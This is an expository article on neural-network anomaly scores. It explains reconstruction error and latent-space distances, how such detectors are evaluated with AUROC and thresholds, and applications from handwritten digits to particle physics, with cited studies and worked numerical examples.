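# Anomaly scores from neural networks: reconstruction error and deviation of internal activations

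## What an anomaly score is and how it is judged

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that differ from ordinary ones. Banks use it to look for fraud, doctors for disease, and factories for damaged parts. Most methods give each input an anomaly score, a number that is higher for inputs the method ranks as more unusual. With a neural network trained on ordinary data, the score can measure either how poorly the network copies an input or how far the network's internal activations are from their usual values.

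A network that reads handwritten digits sorts every image into one of ten classes, 0 to 9, and gives each class a probability. If it is given the letter A, it still outputs a digit, because it has no class for "none of these". It also usually gives one digit a much higher probability than the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier that misread only 1.69% of test digits, and then gave it images of other things. The probability of its top choice averaged 92% on typeface characters, 86% on handwritten characters and 91% on one kind of random noise. A more accurate classifier does not solve the problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, got the test error down to 0.51% and still measured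 an average top probability of 82% on handwritten letters. Taken at face value, the top probability is a poor warning that an input is unlike the training data, which is a reason to look at what else the network computes.

### Normal data, anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

Many experiments of this kind use MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can recognise essentially all of the digits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had collected digits from census employees, meant for training, and from high-school students, meant for testing. Programs that misread fewer than 1% of the employees' digits misread about 10% of the students', so the makers of MNIST mixed the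 two groups. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced each MNIST digit to its original record, including who wrote it.

Normal data are the examples that define what counts as ordinary. "Normal" here does not refer to the Gaussian distribution. An anomaly is an input, or an internal state of a network, that differs from the normal data in a way someone cares about. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not the network handles it correctly.

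Four examples show the difference. A seven with a bar through its stem, as many Europeans write it, is rare among the census employees' digits, but it is valid and belongs to the normal data, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. A letter comes from a different source, so it is OOD, and for a digit reader it is also an anomaly. A scan with a black stripe across the digit is an anomaly even though the writer and the form are the usual ones and only the scanner failed. The students' digits were OOD for a program trained on the employees' digits, but someone who only wanted the right digit would not have called the correctly read ones anomalies.

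Someone must first decide what counts as normal. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a detector for things that are not hot dogs, where hot dogs of every kind, French or American, are normal, and steaks, rice, cats and dogs are all anomalies. They also distinguish semantic anomalies, which belong to a new class, from sensory anomalies, where the class stays the same but the appearance changes. The letter is a semantic anomaly, and the striped digit is a sensory one.

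According to the survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), some researchers use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) interchangeably. Others distinguish them, for example by calling a zebra an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty when horses are normal. Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), distinguishes anomaly detection from OOD detection by training data. Anomaly detection typically has only normal samples to learn from, while OOD detection starts from labelled categories.

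*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as all points *x* where *p*(*x*), the probability density of normal data, is at or below some small number. Any quantity that rises as *p*(*x*) falls can serve as an anomaly score, because only the order of the inputs matters. Nobody knows *p*(*x*) for images with 784 pixels, so a score from a neural network is used as a stand-in for it.

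This definition equates being an anomaly with being improbable, so any score of this type can wrongly flag the crossed seven. Ruff and colleagues accept this consequence. Where cats are normal, they count a rare breed as an anomaly, along with a dog. The opposite error also happens. Hein and colleagues point out that a handwritten "o" or "i" may look exactly like a 0 or a 1. Such a letter is OOD, but no score computed from the image alone could separate it from the digit.

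### Units, layers and autoencoders

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. A common next step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, *t*), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer with inputs *x*, weights *W* and biases *b*, the activations are

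max(0, *Wx* + *b*), taken unit by unit.

Suppose a unit has weights 1 and −2 and bias 0.1. With inputs 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the activation is also 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum is −0.3 and the activation is 0. Different images therefore produce different patterns of activations in the network.

An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its input. One for MNIST might have layers of 784, 128, 16, 128 and 784 units. The encoder maps the 784 pixels to 16 numbers, and the decoder maps those 16 numbers back to 784 pixels. The narrow layer in the middle, called the bottleneck, forces the encoder to compress the whole image into 16 numbers; without it, the network could copy any input by passing every pixel through. The 16 numbers are the coordinates of a point in the latent space. The term "latent space" also covers the space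 of activations at any other layer a researcher examines.

With such a network in hand, one can ask two things about a new image.

Reconstruction error is the size of the mistake a network makes when it copies its input. Suppose a network has to copy each image from a description of only 16 numbers, and every training image was a digit. Sixteen numbers that are enough to describe digits may not be enough to describe a letter, so we would expect the network's copy of a letter to be wrong.

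An anomaly score can be computed by comparing a network's internal activations on a new input with those that normal data produced, for example by measuring the distance between them. This does not require an autoencoder. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) starts from a classifier already trained for another task. It records the range of each unit's output on normal data, then scores a new input by counting the units whose outputs fall outside their ranges.

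### Clean and contaminated training data

Both methods depend on what was in the training data. Clean data contain only normal examples, while contaminated data also contain some unlabeled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe contaminated data as a mixture in which a share *η* of the examples are anomalies. If 600 of the 60,000 scans in a set of digits are actually letters, *η* is 0.01.

Training an autoencoder on those 600 letters also trains it to copy letters. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which autoencoders fairly easily reconstructed the anomalies in their training data, which left the detector unusable. Anomalies in the training data can also widen the recorded ranges of activations. If a unit stays between 0 and 2 on every digit but one letter drives it to 9, the recorded range becomes 0 to 9, and later letters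 can pass unnoticed. Hinkamp and colleagues ask for uncontaminated data when they record the ranges, and as a precaution they cut off the most extreme values at either end, 1% or 0.1% of them depending on the experiment.

Ruff and colleagues consider data confidently verified as entirely normal to be rather rare in practice. The names for the two situations can also be misleading. Bouman and Heskes call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised" and training on an unlabeled mixture of normal and anomalous data "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues find this use of "semi-supervised" confusing and reserve the term for data in which a few examples are labeled as normal or anomalous.

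### From a score to a decision

A score only ranks inputs. To act on it, one picks a threshold *t* and flags every input whose score is *t* or higher. A common way to choose *t* requires no anomalies. For example, one can hold back 1,000 normal digits during training, compute their scores afterwards, and set *t* so that 50 of them reach it. About 5% of future normal digits should then trigger a false alarm, as long as they resemble the ones held back. The digits have to be held back because a network tends to reconstruct its training images a little better than new ones, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low and flag more normal digits than intended.

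A detector's false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of anomalies it flags. Fixing the false-positive rate at 5% does not determine the true-positive rate, because *t* was chosen without using any anomalies.

The right balance between missed anomalies and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Ruff and colleagues contrast two uses in finance. Where fraud analysts can check only a limited number of alarms a day, a detector should be judged by how many of its top-ranked cases are real. A company that automatically blocks a credit card at each alarm has to keep false alarms below a set level, because each one annoys a customer. Ruff and colleagues also give a medical example, using 3,772 records of thyroid patients and healthy people, of which 93 are anomalies. A missed illness is worse than an extra check-up, so they set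 their detector (an older method, without a neural network) to a false-positive rate of about 15%. On test data the rate was 14.8%, and the detector missed no one who was ill. The rate stayed close to its target even though about 2.5% of the training records were unmarked anomalies. However, they tuned the method on a small set with nine labelled anomalies, and many users of anomaly detection have no such set.

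Hinkamp and colleagues mention flagging an input when a fixed fraction of the units, such as 10%, leave their range. This threshold is easier to interpret, but the user cannot predict from it how many false alarms to expect.

### Judging a score across all thresholds

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is an anomaly, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input.

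Suppose three normal inputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies have scores 3 and 5. That makes six pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly with score 5 beats all three normal inputs. The anomaly with score 3 beats 1 and 2 but loses to 4. Five of six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

The name comes from a second way to reach the same number, which is to lower the threshold step by step and note both rates:

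| Threshold | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies flagged | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase when plotted with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. The staircase has height 1/2 over the first third of the axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6.

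An AUROC of 1 means that every anomaly scores above every normal input, which is how Bouman and Heskes define a perfect detector. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs, which does happen with real data. Hinkamp and colleagues trained an autoencoder on everyday photographs and used astronomical images as the anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.186, so the astronomical image got the lower score in more than four out of five pairs of one normal photograph and one astronomical image. The same autoencoder reached 0.947 when the anomalies were optical illusions made from animals.

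Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the raw scores look uninformative. The classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel gave typeface characters an average confidence of 92%, but with low confidence as the anomaly score, the AUROC was still 0.85, since real digits mostly got even higher confidence. A good AUROC also does not guarantee a good threshold. Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.883 for handwritten letters against digits, yet a threshold that let 95% of the digits through also let through 37% of the letters. They list that 37% as a false-positive rate because they, like Yang and colleagues, count normal inputs as the "positive" class. The AUROC is the same under either convention. How common anomalies are affects the share of alarms that are real, but not the AUROC or the two rates.

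An AUROC also depends on which anomalies are in the test set. Real anomalies are scarce, so researchers often run a class-split test, in which some classes of a labelled dataset count as normal and the others as anomalies. Yang and colleagues describe a version with MNIST that treats one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A test with zeros as normal and fives as anomalies follows the same pattern. Ruff and colleagues object that these anomalies are too similar to one another to represent real ones, and that the test may leave out simple faults such as noise.

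They also trained several detectors on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on fifteen kinds of damage. Their autoencoder, scored by reconstruction error, reached an AUROC of 1.00 on digits with added stripes, but only 0.53 on rotated digits and 0.40 on rescaled ones. A second network, scored by distance in its latent space, reached 0.80 on the rescaled digits. On digits with altered brightness, the autoencoder again reached 1.00, while the second network reached only 0.14, far worse than guessing.

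## Reconstruction error as an anomaly score

Reconstruction error is usually calculated as a sum of squared differences between an input and the autoencoder's copy. For an input *x* with *n* values and a copy *x̂*, the score is

*s*(*x*) = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *x̂*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)².

Many researchers, including Bouman and Heskes, divide this sum by *n* and call the result the mean squared error. If every image has 784 pixels, the division does not affect the AUROC.

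The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the normal data.
2. Train the encoder and decoder on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the average squared error small.
3. Compute the error on each normal input set aside, and use a high quantile of these errors, such as the 95th percentile, as the threshold.
4. Copy each new input, compute its error, and flag it if the error reaches the threshold.

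Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, and the network's copy has 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.01, 0, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to a score of 0.14. If 95% of the held-out errors are below 0.10, the detector flags this image.

Practice varies most in the third step. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), which studies faults in helicopter engines, calls a fixed percentile of the training errors a naive choice of threshold. It lists alternatives, including adjusting the threshold to recent errors, or fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors and using it to calculate the threshold for a desired false-alarm rate. Fitting a distribution helps when the desired rate is very low, because 1,000 held-out inputs are too few to directly measure an error threshold that only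 one normal input in 10,000 would exceed.

*Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. Absolute differences keep the physical units of the sensor and react less to occasional spikes. One reading that is off by 1 counts as much as ten readings that are off by 0.1, whereas with squared differences it counts as much as a hundred.

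### The linear case

The same score existed in statistics without any neural network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. After subtracting the mean of the data, one keeps *d* perpendicular directions of length 1 and writes them as the columns of a matrix *V*. With *x* as a row of numbers, the compressed description is *xV*, which has *d* numbers, and the copy is *xVV*ᵀ. What the copy leaves out is perpendicular to every direction kept, so by Pythagoras' theorem

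‖*x* − *xVV*ᵀ‖² = ‖*x*‖² − ‖*xV*‖².

This is the squared distance from *x* to a flat subspace, which is a line if *d* = 1 and a plane if *d* = 2. PCA chooses the subspace that minimizes the sum of these squared distances over the training data.

Suppose all normal points lie on the line *x*₂ = *x*₁, with their mean at the origin. PCA with *d* = 1 keeps the direction (1, 1)/√2. For the point (3, 1), the compressed description is the single number (3 + 1)/√2 = 2√2, and the copy is 2√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2). The two differences are 1 and −1, so the summed squared error is 2. For any point (*x*₁, *x*₂), this PCA replaces both coordinates with their average, so the error is (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/2. The error is 0 for a normal point such as (1, 1), but also for (100, 100), even if it is far from all the training data.

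An autoencoder without ReLUs can do the same calculation. For the point (3, 1), its encoder adds the coordinates to get 4, and its decoder multiplies 4 by one half for each output coordinate, giving (2, 2). An encoder that takes the average and a decoder that repeats it would produce the same copies with different weights. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the error of a linear autoencoder has only one minimum, apart from such interchangeable weights, and that at this minimum the network projects onto the PCA subspace. Every other point where the slope of the error is zero is a saddle point, from which some change of the weights still lowers the error. They also noted that the distance from a new pattern to this subspace gives the network's error on that pattern.

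In 1988, Bourlard and Kamp showed that nonlinear functions in the hidden layer cannot lower the minimum training error of an autoencoder with one hidden layer and a linear decoder. A linear decoder can only add up *d* fixed patterns in different amounts, so all its reconstructions lie in a flat subspace. The best an encoder can do is choose the nearest point in that subspace, which PCA already does.

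### What nonlinear layers change

A nonlinear decoder can place its copies on a curve. Suppose the normal points lie on the parabola *x*₂ = *x*₁², spread evenly between *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₁ = 1. Their mean is (0, 1/3), and they vary most in the horizontal direction, so PCA with *d* = 1 copies every point onto the horizontal line *x*₂ = 1/3. The normal point (1, 1) then has an error of 4/9, which is wrongly higher than the error of 0 for the point (0, 1/3), which is not on the parabola. If the encoder instead keeps *x*₁ and the decoder outputs (*x*₁, *x*₁²), which a network with enough ReLUs can approximate by short straight pieces, the normal point has an error of 0 and the other point has an error of 1/9.

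Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, introduced networks of this kind to find curved as well as straight relations between variables. They have five layers, with the narrowest in the middle. Malthouse, in *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks*, showed that they fit a curve or curved surface to the training data but do not always copy a point to the nearest place on it. For example, the point (0, 1) is equally close to two places on the parabola, one on the left and one on the right, each at a squared distance of 3/4. If the point moves slightly to either side, the place on that side becomes the nearest. An encoder is continuous, so it cannot jump from one place to the other. The encoder above copies (0, 1) to (0, 0) instead, with an error of 1. The error of a nonlinear autoencoder is therefore at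 least the squared distance from the point to the curve, and sometimes more.

In *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA*, Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck (2000) disputed the common belief that autoencoders with a nonlinear hidden layer are equivalent to PCA. They found that such networks can behave differently from PCA and do better at classification. This is compatible with the 1988 proof, which concerns only the lowest possible error on the training data for networks with a linear decoder and does not guarantee that training reaches that minimum.

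### Why anomalies should be hard to copy

By 1995, researchers were using these networks to detect anomalies. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained autoencoders on examples of a single class and used the reconstruction error to decide whether new examples belonged to that class. The same year, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, trained a network to copy spectra measured on a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, the error was small for healthy motors and larger for a faulty one.

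The argument for expecting such results is:

1. Normal data have regularities.
2. The bottleneck forces the network to use these regularities to copy its input.
3. Anomalies lack these regularities.
4. Therefore, the network copies anomalies badly.

The first premise is easy to accept for digits. Ink forms connected strokes, and the corners of the image are almost always empty, so the 784 pixels are far from independent. The second premise holds if the bottleneck is narrow enough. In the linear case, the regularities are the directions of greatest variance, by Baldi and Hornik's theorem.

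The third premise is disputed because an anomaly may share the regularities of the normal data. In *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, An and Cho (2015) repeatedly trained an autoencoder on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. The AUROC was 0.874 when twos were the anomalies but 0.135 when ones were, so the network usually copied a one, which it had never seen, better than the digits it was trained on. An and Cho attribute this to the one being a single vertical stroke, a stroke found in fours, sevens and nines. Sevens and nines were also hard to detect, with AUROCs of 0.508 and 0.548.

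The final step, that anomalous inputs have a large error, is also disputed. Training makes the error small on normal data, but nothing in training makes it large on other inputs. The network may therefore accurately reconstruct even an input that lacks the usual regularities, as Bouman and Heskes found in experiments.

### What happens when the errors are summed

The sum reduces 784 differences to one number, so an anomaly's effect on the score depends on how large it is and how strongly it differs from its surroundings. Suppose a typical normal digit has an error of 20, and 95% of normal digits have errors below 28. Now suppose we add something to a typical digit, in a part of the image that the network otherwise copies perfectly, and the network leaves the addition out of its copy.

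| Addition to the image | Pixels affected | Difference per pixel | Added error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black stripe | 28 | 1 | 28 | 48 |
| Faint stripe | 28 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Black spot | 4 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Grey haze | 784 | 0.2 | 31.4 | 51.4 |
| Very faint haze | 784 | 0.05 | 2 | 22 |

For the haze, the table ignores the overlap with existing errors. Only the black stripe and the grey haze raise the total above 28. The black spot is easy for a person to see but adds less than the ordinary difference between one digit and another. Halving an anomaly's strength divides its contribution by four, so faint anomalies add little to the total unless they cover much of the image.

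One could instead add up the errors in each window of 2 by 2 pixels and use the largest sum as the score. If that score stays below 2 for most normal digits, the black spot, with a score of 4, stands out. But the grey haze adds only 0.16 to each window, so this score can miss it. In sensor data, a fault may cause small errors in several related measurements at once. The study of helicopter engines mentions using the Mahalanobis distance for such faults, because it accounts for how the errors usually vary together.

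### Reconstruction probability

Some pixels are harder to predict than others. The exact edge of a stroke varies between writers, while the corner of an image is almost always white, so the same error is more surprising in the corner. An and Cho's reconstruction probability accounts for this.

It uses a variational autoencoder. For each number in the bottleneck, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the network draws the number from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. The decoder also outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each pixel. Training increases the probability that the network gives the original image, with a penalty that keeps the distributions in the bottleneck close to a standard Gaussian.

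To score an image, one draws several sets of bottleneck numbers, decodes each of them, and averages the log probability density that the decoder assigns to the original image. A low value indicates an anomaly. For one draw, the negative log density is, up to a constant, the sum over all pixels of

(*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) + log *σ*.

Suppose the copy is off by 0.2 at two pixels. At a stroke edge with *σ* = 0.4, the first term is 0.04/0.32 = 0.125. In a corner with *σ* = 0.1, it is 0.04/0.02 = 2, or 16 times as much. The second term penalizes large variances, which keeps the network from shrinking the first term for every error by giving all pixels a large variance. If *σ* is 1 everywhere, the score is half the summed squared error.

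In An and Cho's MNIST test, the variational autoencoder had a higher AUROC than the ordinary autoencoder for nine of the ten digits, and averaged 0.73 over all ten, compared with 0.69. The improvement may not come from the score alone, because the two networks also differed in structure and training. Ones remained almost as hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.136. For sevens, the AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.596, and the sevens that the variational autoencoder detected seemed to include those with a bar through the stem.

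An and Cho also argue that it is easier to set a threshold for a probability, because 1% means the same thing for any data. But for continuous measurements, the decoder outputs a probability density, which depends on the units. Changing one variable from metres to millimetres divides the density by 1,000, so a user would still need held-out normal data to choose the threshold.

### Comparing an error with those of similar inputs

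Whole inputs can also differ in how hard they are to copy. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Weekday readings are complex, so the autoencoder may copy them poorly even when nothing is wrong. At the weekend, even a little activity is suspicious, but it may barely affect the error. A single threshold can therefore cause false alarms on weekdays and miss anomalies at weekends. Similarly, when Goodge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a one or a nine but low for a two or an eight.

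Their method, ARES, finds the ten normal training examples closest to the new input in the latent space and subtracts their median error from the new input's error. Suppose the new input has an error of 0.10. If its neighbours have a median error of 0.02, the result is 0.08, which is suspicious. If their median is 0.06, the result is 0.04, and the input is probably just hard to copy. ARES then adds a term that is larger when the input lies in a sparsely populated part of the latent space. This term can catch the weekend anomalies whose reconstruction errors are small.

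Goodge and colleagues also tested ARES with nine MNIST digits as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. ARES reached an average AUROC of 0.93, while the ordinary and variational autoencoders both scored below 0.85. The gap was smaller with one normal digit and nine kinds of anomaly, where ARES reached 0.98 and the better of the two autoencoders reached 0.97.

ARES depends heavily on clean training data, because an undetected anomaly in the training set can become a neighbour of later anomalies. When anomalies made up 0.5% of the training set, the average AUROC with nine normal digits fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Using 500 neighbours instead of ten raised it to 0.81, but lowered the AUROC with clean data from 0.93 to 0.90.

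### A current use in particle physics

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, use reconstruction error to look for particles that no existing theory predicts. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search for a heavy particle in collisions that the CMS detector recorded from 2016 to 2018. The particle would decay into two lighter ones, each producing a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The physicists trained a variational autoencoder on mostly ordinary jets, so that it would reconstruct unusual jets poorly, and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

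A fixed threshold would have flagged many collisions with a high total mass just because such collisions are rare, so the physicists trained a second network to set the threshold separately for each mass. They kept the 1% of collisions with the most unusual scores and looked for a mass at which more of these occurred than expected. The largest excess was 2.3 standard deviations, at a mass of 4.9 teraelectronvolts. Four other anomaly detection methods also found no excess above 3 standard deviations. Particle physicists usually require 5 to announce a discovery.

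The physicists added simulated signals to simulated data to test whether the methods could have detected a new particle. For the two kinds of signal that Vami compares, all five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal.

CMS also uses anomaly scores to decide which collisions to record. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that the first stage of selection reduces 40 million events per second to 100,000, with a limit of 3.8 microseconds per event. In 2024, two anomaly detectors at this stage selected more than four billion events for storage. One of them, AXOL1TL, ran only its encoder that year, so it did not compute a reconstruction error. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*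 (Giacalone, 2026) reports that a new version in 2025 switched to the summed squared error. For the same number of recorded events, it selected a larger share of most of the simulated signals than the previous version. The new version also had a network to extract features from the data, so the change of score may not account for all of the improvement.

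## Distance from the normal data in latent space

An encoder can provide an anomaly score without a decoder. The encoder turns the normal data into activation vectors, which are stored in full or as a summary. It then does the same for a new input, and the anomaly score is the latent distance, which is how far the new vector lies from those of the normal data.

For the line *x*₂ = *x*₁, PCA with *d* = 1 encodes a point as the single number (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2. Suppose this latent value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the normal data. The point (10, 10) is on the line, so its reconstruction error is 0, but its latent value is 20/√2 ≈ 14.1, about 14 standard deviations from the mean. The point (5, −5) has a latent value of 0, equal to the mean, so latent distance does not flag it as an anomaly. PCA reconstructs it as (0, 0), however, so its summed squared error is 25 + 25 = 50.

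### Three ways to measure the distance

With more than one latent value, there are several ways to define the distance. Let *z* be the activation vector of the new input, written as a row of *d* numbers, and let *μ* be the mean activation vector of the normal data. The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance to the mean, ‖*z* − *μ*‖. It gives deviations in every direction equal weight, which makes sense only if normal activations vary about equally in every direction.

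The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the normal activations vary. It uses their covariance matrix *C*, which holds the variance of each latent value and, for each pair of values, how strongly they vary together. The squared distance is

*D*²(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*) *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ.

If the latent values are uncorrelated, this formula divides each squared deviation by the variance of that value and adds up the results. Two latent values with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 usually rise and fall together. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) are then both at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because normal inputs rarely have one high value and one low one. The method assumes that the normal activations form a single ellipsoidal cloud.

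The distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour is ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖, where *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest of the stored normal vectors. It does not assume that the normal data have any particular shape. If half the normal inputs have a latent value near −5 and the other half near 5, the mean is 0. A new input with the value 0 then gets the lowest possible score from both distances to the mean, but its distance to the nearest neighbours is about 5.

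This flexibility requires more storage. For 50,000 training images with 512 activations each, the three methods need:

| Score | Assumption about normal activations | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the mean | One cloud, equally wide in all directions | 512 |
| Mahalanobis distance | One cloud, shaped like an ellipsoid | About 132,000 |
| Distance to the *k*-th neighbour | New normal inputs land near stored ones | 25.6 million |

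Researchers disagree about how much the storage and search matter. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, argue that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, while *ReMaD* (2026) says nearest-neighbour search may take a lot of computation on large datasets. Sun and colleagues also point out that inverting *C* for the Mahalanobis distance can be numerically unstable. This happens when the activations hardly vary in some direction, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

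The choice of *k* also matters. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for a dataset with ten classes and *k* = 200 for one with a hundred. A larger *k* gives some protection against contaminated training data. With *k* = 1, a single letter among the training digits can give every similar letter a low score, while with *k* = 50 it would take fifty such letters.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold at a high quantile of the distances from each reference input to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. As with reconstruction error, a threshold set this way may be too low for new inputs if the encoder was trained on the reference inputs.

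### How the two scores divide up one distance

In the linear case, latent distance and reconstruction error are two parts of the Mahalanobis distance of the whole input. *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection* (Moghaddam and Pentland, 1995) used this decomposition to find faces and eyes in photographs.

PCA on inputs with *n* values gives *n* perpendicular directions. Let *yᵢ* be how far an input deviates from the mean along direction *i*, and let *λᵢ* be the variance of the normal data along it. The deviations along different directions are uncorrelated, so the full squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of *yᵢ*²/*λᵢ* over all *n* directions. If the autoencoder keeps the first *d* directions, the sum splits in two:

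*D*² = (sum of *yᵢ*²/*λᵢ* over the *d* kept directions) + (sum of *yᵢ*²/*λᵢ* over the *n* − *d* others).

The deviations along the kept directions are the latent values, so the first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance in latent space. The second sum covers the directions that the copy leaves out. The reconstruction error adds up the same squared deviations as the second sum, *yᵢ²*, without dividing them by their variances.

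If the normal points lie exactly on the line *x*₂ = *x*₁, the variance across the line is 0 and we can't divide by it. Suppose instead that they scatter slightly, with a variance of 1 along the line and 0.01 across it. The full distance then detects both (10, 10) and (5, −5) as anomalies. The point (10, 10) has *D*² = 200/1 + 0 = 200, all from the first sum, and (5, −5) has *D*² = 0 + 50/0.01 = 5,000, all from the second.

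Reconstruction error doesn't divide the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, so it can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose PCA drops two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01. An input that deviates by 1 in the first direction has a reconstruction error of 1, but it is only one standard deviation from the mean. An input that deviates by 0.5 in the second direction has an error of 0.25, although it is five standard deviations from the mean.

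Dividing by every variance is often impractical for images. The corner pixels of MNIST digits almost never change, so some variances are zero or nearly zero. Moghaddam and Pentland instead divided the whole reconstruction error by one number, the average variance of the dropped directions. The resulting estimate of *D*² is correct on average for normal data. But it does not fix the ranking in the example, because both errors are divided by the same 0.505.

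They tested how well the combined score could find the left eye in about 7,000 photographs. With five directions kept, it balanced detections against false alarms better than reconstruction error alone. At a detection rate of 95%, it raised almost a hundred times fewer false alarms than a simple comparison with the average eye.

When there are fewer training images than pixels, most of the small variances are unknown. In *Beyond Eigenfaces*, Moghaddam, Wahid and Pentland (1998) suggest fitting a curve to the known variances and extending it to estimate the rest.

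With nonlinear layers there is no such exact split, because training to copy does not determine distances in latent space. For the parabola *x*₂ = *x*₁², an encoder could output *x*₁³ instead of *x*₁, and the decoder could take the cube root. The copies would stay the same, but a point with *x*₁ = 2 would move from 2 to 8 in latent space. Even a linear autoencoder has many sets of weights that produce the same copies, and the Euclidean distance depends on which set it learns, although the Mahalanobis distance does not.

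The two scores can still complement each other in a nonlinear network. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) combines them for handwritten digits, after dividing each by its standard deviation on normal data.

### Encoding the copy again

Another score compares two latent vectors, one from the input and one from its copy. *GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) trained an encoder to turn an image into a vector *z*, a decoder to turn *z* into a copy of the image, and a second encoder to turn the copy into a vector *ẑ*. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between *z* and *ẑ*. If the decoder leaves an anomaly out of the copy, *ẑ* won't encode it and should differ from *z*.

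The two encoders have the same structure but separate weights. Training reduces three quantities on normal images: the difference between an image and its copy, the difference between *z* and *ẑ*, and a measure of how easily another network can distinguish copies from real images.

The score is zero whenever the second encoder exactly reverses the decoder. PCA, for example, encodes (5, −5) as 0, decodes 0 as (0, 0), and encodes (0, 0) as 0 again. The second encoding matches the first for all other points too, so the score is always 0 and can't detect anomalies. The method works only if the second encoder reverses the decoder for normal inputs and fails to do so for anomalies. Training encourages the encoder to reverse the decoder for normal inputs but does not ensure that it fails for anomalies.

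Akcay and colleagues tested the method on X-ray images of baggage, treating harmless contents as normal. The AUROC was 0.747 for guns, 0.662 for gun parts and 0.520 for knives, so the method detected knives barely better than chance. They attribute this to the simple shape of knives. On a second set of X-ray images, with complete firearms as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.882.

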